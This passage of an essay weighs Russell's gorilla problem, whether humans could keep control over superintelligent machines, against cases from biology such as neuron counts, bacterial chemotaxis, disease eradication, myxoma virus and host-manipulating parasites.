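# Intelligence gaps between species, and whether a large gap makes control or coexistence more likely

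## The question and how intelligence is compared across species

The gorilla problem is the question of whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named the problem and bases his argument on an analogy with gorillas. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Humans became far more intelligent, and gorillas' survival now depends on what people decide. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes Russell as writing that the gorillas' species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". By this reasoning, building a machine more intelligent than people would put people in the gorillas' position.

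The argument has spread well beyond its author. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) repeated it, noting that gorillas and people still share almost 98 percent of their genes, so a modest biological difference went with an enormous difference in power. Russell was still explaining it to a general audience in December 2025, in The Diary Of CEO's podcast interview *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues more generally that intelligence gives people power over other species, that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that people therefore face the task of keeping power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

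The usual reply is that people are also far more intelligent than bacteria, yet bacteria still kill them. The newsletter The Fight to Spread Life gives the example of a frog that falls prey to larvae with a much simpler nervous system, then adds spiders that catch bats, crabs that take seabirds, and the microbes that infect everybody. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues extend the point to whole species in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. In the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago, land plants diversified quickly and changed the atmosphere. This probably helped to cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

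The plants show that a species can destroy others without any intelligence. Russell's argument depends on intelligence helping a species that has it, and the plants do not settle whether it does. Richards and colleagues also say they know of no case, apart from humans, in which a more intelligent species wiped out a less intelligent one. That could mean that intelligence matters little here, or that human intelligence is unlike that of other species. The gorilla and the bacterium are also single, hand-picked cases. People have exterminated a few species, farmed some, fought others for thousands of years without winning, and ignored most, and a general claim about intelligence and power should fit all of these outcomes.

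### Three hypotheses about the gap

Call the difference in intelligence between two parties, by whatever measure, the intelligence gap. Three hypotheses about it are worth testing:

- A larger gap gives the more intelligent party more control over the other.
- A larger gap gives the more intelligent party less control.
- Danger is greatest when the gap is small.

The three hypotheses make different predictions. If control grows with the gap, microbes and insects should be the easiest for people to control and other apes the hardest. If control shrinks with the gap, the order should be reversed, with apes confined and bacteria widespread. If danger peaks at a small gap, the species closest to people in ability should suffer the worst outcomes, and less intelligent species should fare better.

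In one version of the claim that control grows with the intelligence gap, it grows in steps rather than steadily. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, questions whether the smarter animal usually wins, since the most intelligent kind of animal in an area does not generally control the ecosystem. The post suggests instead that there is a qualitative divide, where animals on one side beat animals on the other and differences within a side matter little. This would make most animal comparisons useless as evidence, because a rat's advantage over a bee would tell us almost nothing about a person's advantage over a rat. The post leaves open whether a second divide separates people from some future AI.

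The idea that control becomes less likely as the intelligence gap grows combines two separate claims. The first is that a more intelligent species may be unable to control very simple organisms, which tend to be small, numerous and quick to breed, and so hard to get rid of. The second is that it may have little interest in controlling them. The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* sorts relations between unequal species into mutual benefit (people and honeybees), avoidance (people and jellyfish) and indifference (people and plankton), and argues that all three are far more common than conquest. It adds that the plankton comparison becomes more plausible the further an AI's abilities exceed ours, because people pay almost no attention to creatures far less capable than themselves.

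This is surely right as a count of species, but the count makes the argument look stronger than it is. Most of the ignored species live where people don't, and the essay concedes that indifference has gone badly for the plants and animals of the rainforest. Indifference also doesn't show whether a stronger party has control, only what it does with any control it has. A town that ignores a pond can still drain it. The ignored species are therefore evidence about how often control leads to harm, but they don't show that control weakens as the intelligence gap widens.

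The small-gap hypothesis holds that species of similar intelligence are more dangerous to each other because they are rivals. They tend to want the same food and land, and each can do the other enough damage to make a first strike tempting. A species much less intelligent than its neighbour is more helpless but also less worth attacking. The hypothesis is compatible with the claim that control grows with the gap, because the most helpless species need not be the one in the most danger.

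### Intelligence, control and coexistence

Russell uses "agent" to mean anything that perceives and acts. Intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across many kinds of environment. Control is the power to decide what another party does or whether it survives.

These definitions are dangerously close. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, which sounds much like intelligence with opponents added. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, another forum post, goes further and treats intelligence as the ability to choose despite opposition. The more intelligent party then has control by definition, so cases such as gorillas and bacteria could not be evidence for or against the claim. The three hypotheses can be tested only if intelligence is measured without first looking at who won.

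Motive is also a separate matter. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce that drive, any more than horns do. An animal can lack control, have it without using it, or use it.

Control from below is control of a more intelligent party by a less intelligent one. People would need it over a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds them in nearly every cognitive task. It is more than the absence of control from above. People may fail to control a bacterium without the bacterium controlling people, and very often neither side controls the other. (For an organism that cannot decide anything the word has to stretch a little: a parasite controls its host to the extent that the parasite's inherited traits settle what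 the host does.)

Coexistence means that both parties persist for a long time, whether through mutual benefit, avoidance, neglect or protection. Chickens and people meet this minimal definition, even though people decide when nearly all of the world's billions of chickens die.

The chicken illustrates a distinction often missing from both the gorilla argument and the bacteria reply, between control over an individual, a population and a species. An unarmed person alone with a tiger will probably lose, but people collectively decide whether there will be tigers because they have weapons, numbers and cunning, the means that Transpolitica lists. The pattern reverses with bacteria. Soap removes the individuals on a pair of hands and a course of drugs usually clears the population in a patient, but nobody knows how to remove *Escherichia coli*, the common gut bacterium, from the planet. A good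 part of the disagreement comes from comparing the deaths of individual people with the fate of gorillas as a species.

### Tests of behaviour

Setting animals problems is the natural way to rank them, but it easily goes wrong because people design the tests and bias them towards human senses, movements and motives, as Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence*. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more readily by smell than through other senses, so a visual puzzle will understate their ability. The experimenter also can't tell an animal what the goal is and has to reward it until it catches on, so the result mixes the ability to work out the task with the ability to do it.

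There is also little to check a score against. A child's IQ predicts school results, but IQ places a child relative to other children and has no meaning for a bee. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They mean this as a warning about bad standards, but it also points to something real about bacteria, which the last part of this section discusses.

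Some writers conclude that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be measured. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, objects to graphs that show it rising along one scale, like loudness in decibels, from small animals to geniuses. An essay in The New Atlantis gives the example of dogs, which read human tone, gesture and posture in ways that chimpanzees cannot, even though people invariably rank chimpanzees higher. Russell makes the same point about machines, comparing a search engine, which has excellent memory but no ability to plan, with a chess program, for which the reverse is true.

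This is a reason to doubt exact rankings, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a large gap can exist. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* examines Kelly's claims and finds them unconvincing as reasons to think that superhuman AI will not come. One party can be better than another at almost everything, and then it hardly matters how the separate abilities are weighted. Noahpinion's *You are no longer the smartest type* makes this argument about AI, granting that any measure of intelligence can be disputed and pointing instead to results such as gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among animals, a person is better than a honeybee at almost everything, but whether a dog or a chimpanzee does better depends on the test.

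### Counting neurons

One advantage of counting neurons is that it doesn't require an animal's cooperation. The most widely used mammal counts come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stains the nuclei from neurons, counts them in small samples and estimates the total from those. The human and rat figures below come from her 2009 review *The human brain in numbers*, and the elephant figures come from her group's *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014). The gorilla figures are partly estimates based on how primate brains scale with size.

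| Organism | Neurons in total | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | 0 | none |
| Bacterium | 0 | none |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*, hermaphrodite) | 302 | no cortex |
| Ant | about 250,000, varying by species | no cortex |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | no cortex |
| Rat | about 200 million | about 31 million |
| Gorilla | about 33 billion | about 9 billion |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 16 billion |
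| African elephant | about 257 billion | about 5.6 billion |

Neuron counts in secondary tables differ, sometimes by a lot. *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (Gale, Wandel and Hill, 2019) lists 207 billion neurons for the elephant and 103 million for the rat, using figures compiled from several sources. In both sets of figures, the elephant has more than twice as many neurons as a person.

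That is a problem if the column is supposed to rank intelligence. Roughly 98 percent of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that does much of the work of coordinating movement, including the trunk's. The cortex, which mammals rely on for flexible behaviour and planning, has only about a third as many neurons in an elephant as in a person. In the column for cortical neurons, people rank first and elephants rank below gorillas.

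Anyone who prefers the cortical count to the total count because it ranks humans first has assumed the answer. Gale and colleagues do something similar when they reject the total count because elephants are "not very intelligent", a judgment they must have based on something other than the count. The cortical count may not rank humans first either. Mortensen and colleagues, in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), used a different counting method and found about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human figure. The cortical count also can't be used for animals without a cortex. A honeybee navigates, forages, builds and communicates with its hive using only a million neurons, which led Gale and colleagues to conclude that the programming matters at least as much as the capacity.

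Only coarse comparisons remain valid. Thousandfold gaps, such as the one between worm and bee, do go with clear differences in the range of things an animal can do, but a factor of two or three means very little.

### A formula for intelligence in general

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to a human, a dog, a fly or a chatbot without favouring any particular body or set of senses. They started from the informal idea of an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turned each part of it into mathematics:

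$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a complete rule for what to do after any history of observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all computable environments, meaning every world that a computer program could simulate, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The agent's intelligence, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the sum of expected reward times weight over all environments.

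The formula gives higher scores to agents that do well across many environments. An agent that is superb at only one thing earns reward in the few environments where that skill is useful and little elsewhere. The score doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, so an agent with no neurons can score above zero.

Nobody can calculate this measure for a gorilla, because no general procedure computes $K$ and no one can test a gorilla in every possible environment. A deeper fault is that the measure depends on the choice of reference computer. Changing the computer changes each $K$ by no more than a fixed number of bits, but $K$ sits in an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits can multiply a weight by about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take any computable behaviour, however stupid, and construct an environment that acts normally as long as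 the agent sticks to that behaviour but gives no further reward once it deviates. They then choose a reference computer on which this environment has a very short program, and hence a very large weight. The stupid behaviour can then score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to be optimal, can score close to the minimum when the computer is chosen to favour another agent. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", although Hutter helped to invent it.

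*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds the complaint that the weighting favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, the paper points out, and yet the score depends almost completely on the ones at or below 100. (That may be putting it too strongly, because complex environments are so numerous that together they weigh more than any one of them would suggest. The bias towards simplicity is there all the same.)

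It is less clear how much the choice of reference machine matters in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports a test that samples random programs from one simple reference machine and scores learning algorithms on them. The algorithms that the experimenters expected to be more intelligent got higher scores, and small changes to the machine made little difference to the results. The test covered only one family of machines and a handful of artificial agents, and it included no animals. Still, it suggests that a reference machine has to be specially chosen to produce perverse rankings. Any reasonable weighting puts a human far above a honeybee and a honeybee above a bacterium. Reasonable weightings could easily disagree about whether an elephant ranks above a gorilla, and the formula provides no way to choose between those weightings.

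Comparisons based on behaviour, neurons and mathematics broadly agree. They support sorting species into wide bands (microbes, insects, most mammals, great apes, people) but become unreliable within a band. This is a particular problem for the small-gap hypothesis, which depends on knowing which gaps are small.

### Whether bacteria are cognitive agents

Researchers disagree about whether the scale applies at all to the simplest organisms. The standard example is chemotaxis, the way a bacterium finds its way towards food.

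*E. coli* swims by turning thin filaments called flagella. When the motors at their base turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and the cell runs forward for about a second. When motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles briefly, then sets off in a new, random direction. The cell can't steer, so it reaches food by changing how long it runs before tumbling. Receptors in its membrane bind nutrients such as the amino acid aspartate. An empty receptor keeps an enzyme active, and the enzyme attaches phosphate to a small protein that travels to the motors and makes them switch to clockwise. When a receptor binds aspartate, the enzyme becomes less active and the cell tumbles less often. Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly add or remove small chemical tags on the receptors, which returns the receptors' activity to its usual level within seconds to minutes. The tags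 thus record recent conditions, and the cell responds to the difference between those conditions and current ones. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell gradually moves towards the food.

In *The gradient-sensing mechanism in bacterial chemotaxis* (1972), Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria compare concentrations over time. They rapidly mixed swimming *Salmonella* into a solution with a higher but uniform concentration of an attractant, so no direction led to more of it. The cells still swam smoothly, as though heading for food, and after a while went back to tumbling normally.

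Some biologists see a cell as a cognitive agent if it has senses, a short memory and behaviour that serves its survival. In *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning*, Slijepcevic (2020) defends this view for all organisms "from bacteria to animals" and treats colonies of interacting bacteria as brain-like entities. He admits that most biologists avoid calling bacteria intelligent and that the field he calls natural intelligence has no properly defined unifying principles.

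The opposing view is that all of this is chemistry that works without anyone understanding it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of ability "competence without comprehension." Blair Fix applies the phrase to microbes in *No AI does not pose an existential risk to humanity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2023), arguing that viruses take over a host's copying machinery without understanding the genetic code, and bacteria live in extreme environments without knowing any biochemistry.

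Much of the disagreement is over what counts as cognitive. If sensing, an internal record and useful action are enough, the bacterium qualifies, and a thermostat with a little memory nearly does too (Russell calls even an ordinary thermostat an agent). If an organism must represent an action it has not taken and compare the likely results, chemotaxis falls far short. Slijepcevic makes a stronger claim than either position needs when he writes that the observing capacities of bacteria and people do not differ fundamentally. The memory in chemotaxis is very short and covers a limited set of chemicals. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the dispute because it scores intelligence by degree, whether or not we call the organism cognitive. A bacterium earns some score from environments where climbing a gradient helps, but in vastly more environments it has nothing useful to do.

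### What an individual can do and what a lineage can do

Bacteria are hard to beat, even though a single bacterium is so limited, because people rarely contend with just one. They usually contend with a lineage, or line of descent, which can adapt by natural selection even when none of its members can think.

The mechanism requires only copying, error and unequal survival. Each time a cell divides, it copies its DNA and occasionally makes a mistake, called a mutation. Most mutations have no effect or do harm. Occasionally one lets its carrier survive something that kills its neighbours, and a disproportionate share of the next generation descends from that carrier. People describe this as a lineage searching for a solution, which is useful shorthand as long as one remembers that nothing in the lineage is searching.

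A small flask of dense *E. coli* culture can produce most of the possible single-letter changes to the bacterium's genome in a few rounds of division. Laboratory *E. coli* picks up roughly one new mutation per thousand cell divisions. The flask holds about ten billion cells, so some ten million new mutations arise each time the population divides. The genome has about 4.6 million letters, and each can change into three others, which makes around 14 million possible single-letter changes. In rich broth, a round of division takes about twenty minutes. That is the bacterium's generation time, the average time between an organism's birth and that of its offspring. The human generation time is about 25 years. At those rates, a day in the flask covers as many generations as 1,800 years of human history.

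This kind of search has no foresight, so it can't go through a harmful change to reach a useful one. If a defence needs two particular changes and the first is fatal without the second, both must appear in the same division. That happens roughly once in 10²⁰ divisions, so the lineage may never find a solution that a chemist could sketch on paper. Each failed attempt also leaves cells dead or stunted. A person can think through bad plans without being harmed by them and teach the good one to others, which is how human knowledge builds up over generations.

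The two sides of the original quarrel are therefore comparing different things. The undisputed claim that people are more intelligent than bacteria compares individuals. The claim that people cannot beat bacteria compares human planning with a lineage's search, in a contest over survival, the one thing that natural selection works on. Human intelligence has clearly helped people survive and reproduce, as a population of eight billion shows, so Fix goes too far in concluding that intelligence is irrelevant in evolutionary terms and that only competence at surviving and reproducing counts. But he is right that this competence can come from trial and error on a vast scale, without any thought. Calling the lineage intelligent in the sense defined above would be a stretch, because it is good at only one "goal", and even that is a goal only in a loose sense.

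Numbers and speed can thus substitute for thought in some contests, and the outcome may depend on how completely the planner's first attack succeeds. If the attack kills every cell in the flask, selection has nothing to act on, but killing 99.99 percent of ten billion cells leaves a million survivors. Any cells with a heritable trait that made the attack less effective will be over-represented among them.

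## Viruses and parasites

A virus can do even less than a bacterium. It consists of genes in a protein coat, sometimes with a fatty envelope, and it does nothing outside a living cell because it cannot take in food or make its own proteins. Poliovirus, one of the smallest, carries about 7,500 letters of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. When a particle bumps into a human cell that has the right surface protein, the coat changes shape and the RNA slips inside. The cell's protein-making machinery then reads the viral RNA as if it were the cell's own. Some of the resulting proteins copy the RNA, and others form coats around the copies. Within about eight hours, the cell bursts and releases thousands of new particles.

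An individual poliovirus particle has no intelligence. It senses nothing, records nothing and has one response to one kind of contact, whereas *E. coli* compares present conditions with recent ones. Some viruses come a little closer to intelligence. Lambda, which infects *E. coli*, either destroys the cell or lies dormant in its DNA, depending partly on how many copies of the virus got in. But proteins inside the infected cell control this switch, and the particle plays no part. A lineage of viruses can still adapt quickly, as a lineage of bacteria can.

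### Smallpox, rinderpest and the conditions for eradication

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the virus now exists only in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, when the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977.

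The smallpox eradication campaign had several advantages that had little to do with its planners' intelligence. One was that the virus infected only people, so it was gone once it stopped spreading among them. Yellow fever has had an excellent vaccine since the 1930s, but the Rockefeller Foundation gave up its plan to eradicate the disease after researchers discovered that the virus also circulates among forest monkeys.

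Smallpox was also easy to detect. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, patients passed the virus on mostly after the rash appeared, and survivors did not remain carriers. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for the whole population, so his team looked for patients and vaccinated the people around them, which stopped the outbreak. The method worked because the disease took nearly two weeks to appear, and vaccination in the first few days after exposure could still prevent it. Campaigns elsewhere adopted this approach, which is called ring vaccination.

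The vaccine was a live relative of the smallpox virus. The two share many surface proteins, so immunity to one protects against the other. Those proteins hardly changed, so the same vaccine worked in every country for the entire campaign. Influenza viruses, by contrast, change their surfaces so fast that manufacturers update the vaccine every year, and wild birds carry them too. Freeze-drying kept the smallpox vaccine usable for weeks in tropical heat. The vaccine also left a scar, so health workers could see at a glance who had received it.

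The only other virus people have eradicated is rinderpest, a relative of measles that killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa in the 1890s. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and the international animal health authorities declared the disease eradicated in 2011. A single vaccine gave lifelong protection against every strain. Wild buffalo also caught rinderpest, but the infection died out among them once vaccination had cleared it from cattle. The rule about animal reservoirs therefore applies only to populations that a campaign can't reach and that can sustain the virus by themselves.

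### Polio

Polio was supposed to be the next disease eradicated, but it still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. When the global campaign began in 1988, polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year. Wild polio cases have since fallen by 99.9 percent, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). Two of the three wild types were declared extinct in 2015 and 2019, according to VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026), leaving only type 1.

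| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 74 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 |
| 2026 | 42 (to early November) | 12 (to 4 December) |

Afghanistan and Pakistan together had at least 54 polio cases in 2026, already more than the 52 in all of 2025. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). The latest counts come from VOA's report for Afghanistan and Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026) for Pakistan.

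Poliovirus has no animal reservoir and a stable surface, and the vaccine is cheap and effective. The main biological difference from smallpox is that most polio infections go unnoticed. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) explains that the virus multiplies in the intestine, spreads mostly through traces of faeces, and only occasionally invades the nervous system. About one infection in 200 causes paralysis. By the time a doctor sees a paralysed child, the virus may have passed through hundreds of other children who seemed well, so vaccinating that child's contacts is not enough to contain it. Health workers have to vaccinate almost every young child in the country repeatedly.

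Small gaps in polio vaccination can have serious consequences. Officials said that a vaccination drive in December 2025 reached more than 98 percent of Pakistan's 45 million target children, according to The Independent's *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025*. That would mean the drive missed as many as 900,000 children, and they are clustered. In Bannu, a north-western district with four of Pakistan's twelve cases in 2026, security restrictions have kept vaccinators away from some children. Militants and some hard-line clerics spread the false claim that the vaccine causes infertility. The Independent reports that more than 200 polio workers and police guards have been killed since the 1990s.

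In Afghanistan, the Taliban suspended house-to-house polio vaccination in the autumn of 2024 and allowed vaccination only at mosques and other fixed sites. A former UNICEF officer told VOA that families cannot get their children to the mosques and the country has too few women vaccinators. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports, however, that the Afghan authorities attribute the increase in cases to the mass return of refugees from Pakistan.

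Neither explanation fits the numbers neatly. Pakistan's cases were falling while Afghanistan's doubled, which counts against the idea that returning refugees brought polio with them. The timing of the ban is also a poor fit. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) gives only two Afghan cases for 2022 and six for 2023. The count then jumped to 25 in a year that was mostly over when the ban began, and it fell slightly in the ban's first full year. Both causes probably contributed, since returning families often miss vaccination and door-to-door vaccinators are the most likely to find their children.

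Natural selection has caused one problem for the campaign. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus, which can spread from child to child where few are immune. As it spreads it mutates, and it sometimes regains the ability to paralyse. (The table leaves out these cases.) Wild poliovirus survives because people in some places block delivery of the vaccine, not because the virus has evolved a way around it.

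### The myxoma virus and the rabbits

A contest between a virus and its host can lead to coexistence rather than eradication. Myxoma virus and the European rabbit have been in an evolutionary arms race for more than seventy years, and both survive. In such a race, each side's adaptations select for counter-adaptations in the other.

Myxoma virus comes from South America, where it causes a harmless skin growth in a wild rabbit called the tapeti. Mosquitoes and fleas carry it between animals. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* describes how the viral proteins that hold off the tapeti's immune system overwhelm the European rabbit's. In 1950 Australian scientists released the virus against the European rabbits that were ruining the country's pastures. It killed an estimated 99.8 percent of the rabbits that caught it and spread across their entire Australian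 range within five years.

Over the following decades, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected virus from the field and tested it on laboratory rabbits. The ancestors of these rabbits had never met the disease, so any change in their death rate had to come from the virus. Within two years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly weaker strains dominated in the wild, even though people kept releasing the lethal original. The weaker strains still killed 90 to 99 percent of infected rabbits, a range that later widened to between 60 and 95 percent.

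A standard model from the ecologists Roy Anderson and Robert May shows why a virus might become milder without becoming mild. The number of new infections that one infected animal causes, in a population where all the others are susceptible, is

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta N}{\mu + \alpha + \gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of susceptible animals and $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected animal passes the virus to each of them. The denominator adds up the ways an infection can end: the animal dies of something else (at rate $\mu$), the virus kills it ($\alpha$) or it recovers ($\gamma$). Reducing $\alpha$ makes infections last longer, and if nothing else changed, a harmless virus would always spread best.

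Mosquitoes pick up myxoma virus from infected skin lesions. The original strain usually killed a rabbit in less than two weeks, after which mosquitoes could no longer pick up the virus from it. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that very weak strains also spread poorly, because the rabbit's immune system could control them. This raises the recovery rate $\gamma$ and lowers the transmission rate $\beta$. Strains of intermediate virulence spread best, and they commonly kept a rabbit alive and infectious for 17 to 28 days before killing it.

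The rabbits also evolved resistance. Near Lake Urana in New South Wales, Fenner's group caught young wild rabbits after successive epidemics and infected them with the same strain of the virus each time. The strain killed about 90 percent of rabbits with no inherited resistance, but only about a quarter of those caught after seven epidemics.

By the 1990s the virus had become deadlier again. Samples from that decade caused immune collapse in laboratory rabbits instead of the usual skin swellings, and some killed faster than the 1950 strain. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* interprets this as an adaptation to the rabbits' growing resistance. This is plausible, but nobody observed the selection directly, and a virus that is severe in laboratory rabbits may do much less harm to wild ones. The evidence for the earlier changes is stronger because they happened twice.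 Myxoma also spread through Europe after a separate release in France, and there too the virus weakened while the rabbits became resistant.

In Australia, selection favoured whatever degree of harm spread the virus best, and that degree changed when the rabbits changed. For a time the results had seemed to confirm the theory that parasites and hosts evolve towards peaceful coexistence, which was partly why the microbiologist René Dubos admired Fenner's work, according to *René Dubos, tuberculosis, and the “ecological facets of virulence”*. The lethal strains of the 1990s are hard to reconcile with that theory. The people who released the virus greatly reduced the rabbit population but did not eliminate it. A common estimate is that it fell from 600 million to 100 million in two years. It then partly recovered, and in the 1990s a second virus began to spread among the rabbits.

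### Whether a complex immune system protects its owner any better

Stephen Hedrick, an immunologist at the University of California, San Diego, uses the logic of the arms race to argue that the elaborate immune system of vertebrates protects them from parasites no better than simpler defences protect an ant, a lobster or an oak.

All animals have innate immunity, which recognises chemical features common to many microbes. Jawed vertebrates also have adaptive immunity. They make vast numbers of white blood cells, each of which shuffles segments of its genes to build a receptor of more or less random shape. When an invader fits one of these receptors, the cell carrying it multiplies, and some of its descendants persist for years as a memory of the infection. Kvell, Cooper and colleagues (2007), in *Blurring Borders*, compare this process to natural selection occurring within days inside a single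 animal.

Hedrick grants that an animal with a better immune system than its neighbours gains from it. But its descendants spread until everyone has the improvement, and by then the parasites, which breed much faster, have adapted to it. The burden of disease settles at whatever level parasites can impose without destroying the hosts they depend on. In a phrase that Joly (2006), in *Various hypotheses on MHC evolution*, quotes from Hedrick's 2004 essay, the immune system is "the cause of its own necessity". (Biologists know the general idea as the Red Queen hypothesis.)

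A child born without adaptive immunity will die of ordinary infections unless doctors intervene, yet the ocean quahog, a clam that also lacks it, can live for more than 200 years. Hedrick argues that the child dies because human parasites evolved in hosts with adaptive immunity, while the clam's parasites evolved in hosts without it. He made the case again in *Immune system* (2009), a letter to *Science* subtitled "not so superior". He thinks population density and contact between hosts matter more than the details of immunity, and that farming and cities may have made people the most diseased species of all.

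One objection is that the supposedly simple systems are also sophisticated. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* describes them as "far from simple" and as having long-term memory. Kvell and colleagues give the example of ribbon worms, which reject tissue grafts from other species and retain a memory of them for three months. If so, Hedrick's finding that the two defences are about equal is much less surprising, because both are sophisticated.

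Joly points out that adaptive immunity arose twice. Lampreys and hagfish, the surviving jawless fish, build their receptors from a completely different family of proteins than jawed vertebrates do. He argues that such a burdensome system would be unlikely to evolve twice unless it gave a very large advantage. This is persuasive about an initial advantage, but Hedrick doesn't deny that there was one. He claims that parasites later took it away, and the number of times adaptive immunity arose has no bearing on that.

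A harder problem for Hedrick is that "protected" could refer to populations or to individuals. Two species may persist equally well while their members face very different risks. Kvell and colleagues describe invertebrates as surviving infection largely as populations. A new disease kills many individuals, and those that happen to resist it live on. Oysters can recover from such losses because they release millions of eggs, but elephants have too few young to do so. In the mathematical model in *The evolution of costly acquired immune memory* (Best and Hoyle, 2013), investment in immune memory peaks at long or intermediate lifespans, depending on how long immunity lasts. If so, vertebrates may have needed adaptive immunity just to do as well as clams. The system also harms the animals that have it. *The evolution of powerful yet perilous immune systems* (Graham, Schrom and Metcalf, 2021)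 cites COVID-19, in which the immune response itself causes some of the harm.

Nobody has measured the total parasite burdens of clams, oaks and mammals well enough to compare them. Lifespan is a poor substitute, since a quahog in cold water ages slowly for reasons unrelated to infection. I would be surprised if the burdens were exactly equal.

 

Hedrick's argument is also about evolutionary time, but people no longer have to wait for defenses to evolve. A vaccine gives the adaptive immune system a memory of a pathogen before infection. The final campaign to eradicate smallpox took about ten years, even though the virus had had thousands of years to adapt to human immune systems.

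### Parasites that change what their hosts do

Some parasites change their host's behaviour as well as surviving its defences. These are the clearest cases of control from below.

Rabies virus has five genes. It usually enters through a bite and travels along a nerve to the spinal cord and brain. From there it spreads to the salivary glands, so the saliva is full of virus at about the time the animal's behaviour changes. In the "furious" form of the disease, a dog becomes restless and bites without provocation. Throat spasms make it hard to swallow, so the saliva stays in the mouth and the bite passes the virus on.

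The protein on the rabies virus's surface may be part of the mechanism. In *Rabies virus modifies host behaviour* (2017), Karsten Hueffer and colleagues studied a short stretch of this protein that resembles a snake venom toxin and blocks certain receptors on nerve cells. When they injected this fragment into the brains of mice, the mice became much more active. Hyperactivity is not the same as biting, though, and many rabid animals develop a paralytic form of the disease and never attack. Rabies makes a bite more likely, but it doesn't determine whom an infected dog bites or when.

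*Ophiocordyceps* fungi control their hosts precisely, making infected carpenter ants die where the fungus can reproduce. A spore lands on an ant, bores through its outer shell and multiplies inside. After some days the ant leaves its nest and its usual trails, climbs a plant and bites into the underside of a leaf. Its jaws lock, it dies, and a stalk grows out of the back of its head and drops spores on the forest floor. In a Thai forest, Sandra Andersen and colleagues found most of the dead ants about 25 centimetres above the ground (*The Life of a Dead Ant*, 2009). When they moved some of the ants up to the canopy or down to the forest floor, the fungus failed to develop normally.

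The fungus may not need to enter the brain. Maridel Fredericksen and colleagues (2017) imaged ants at the moment of the bite and found fungal cells throughout the body, wrapped around the muscles and joined into networks, but none in the brain. Chemicals from the fungus could still act on the brain from outside. The fungus's control is also limited to certain species. In *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite* (2014), Charissa de Bekker and colleagues infected several ant species with one fungus. It killed all of them, but caused the fatal bite only in species it infects in nature.

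*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, is the most famous example but also the least certain. It can reproduce sexually only in cats, and it often reaches them inside a rodent. For *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (2000), Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald put rats in outdoor pens with different scents in the corners. Healthy rats avoided the corner that smelled of cat, while infected rats avoided it less and some preferred it.

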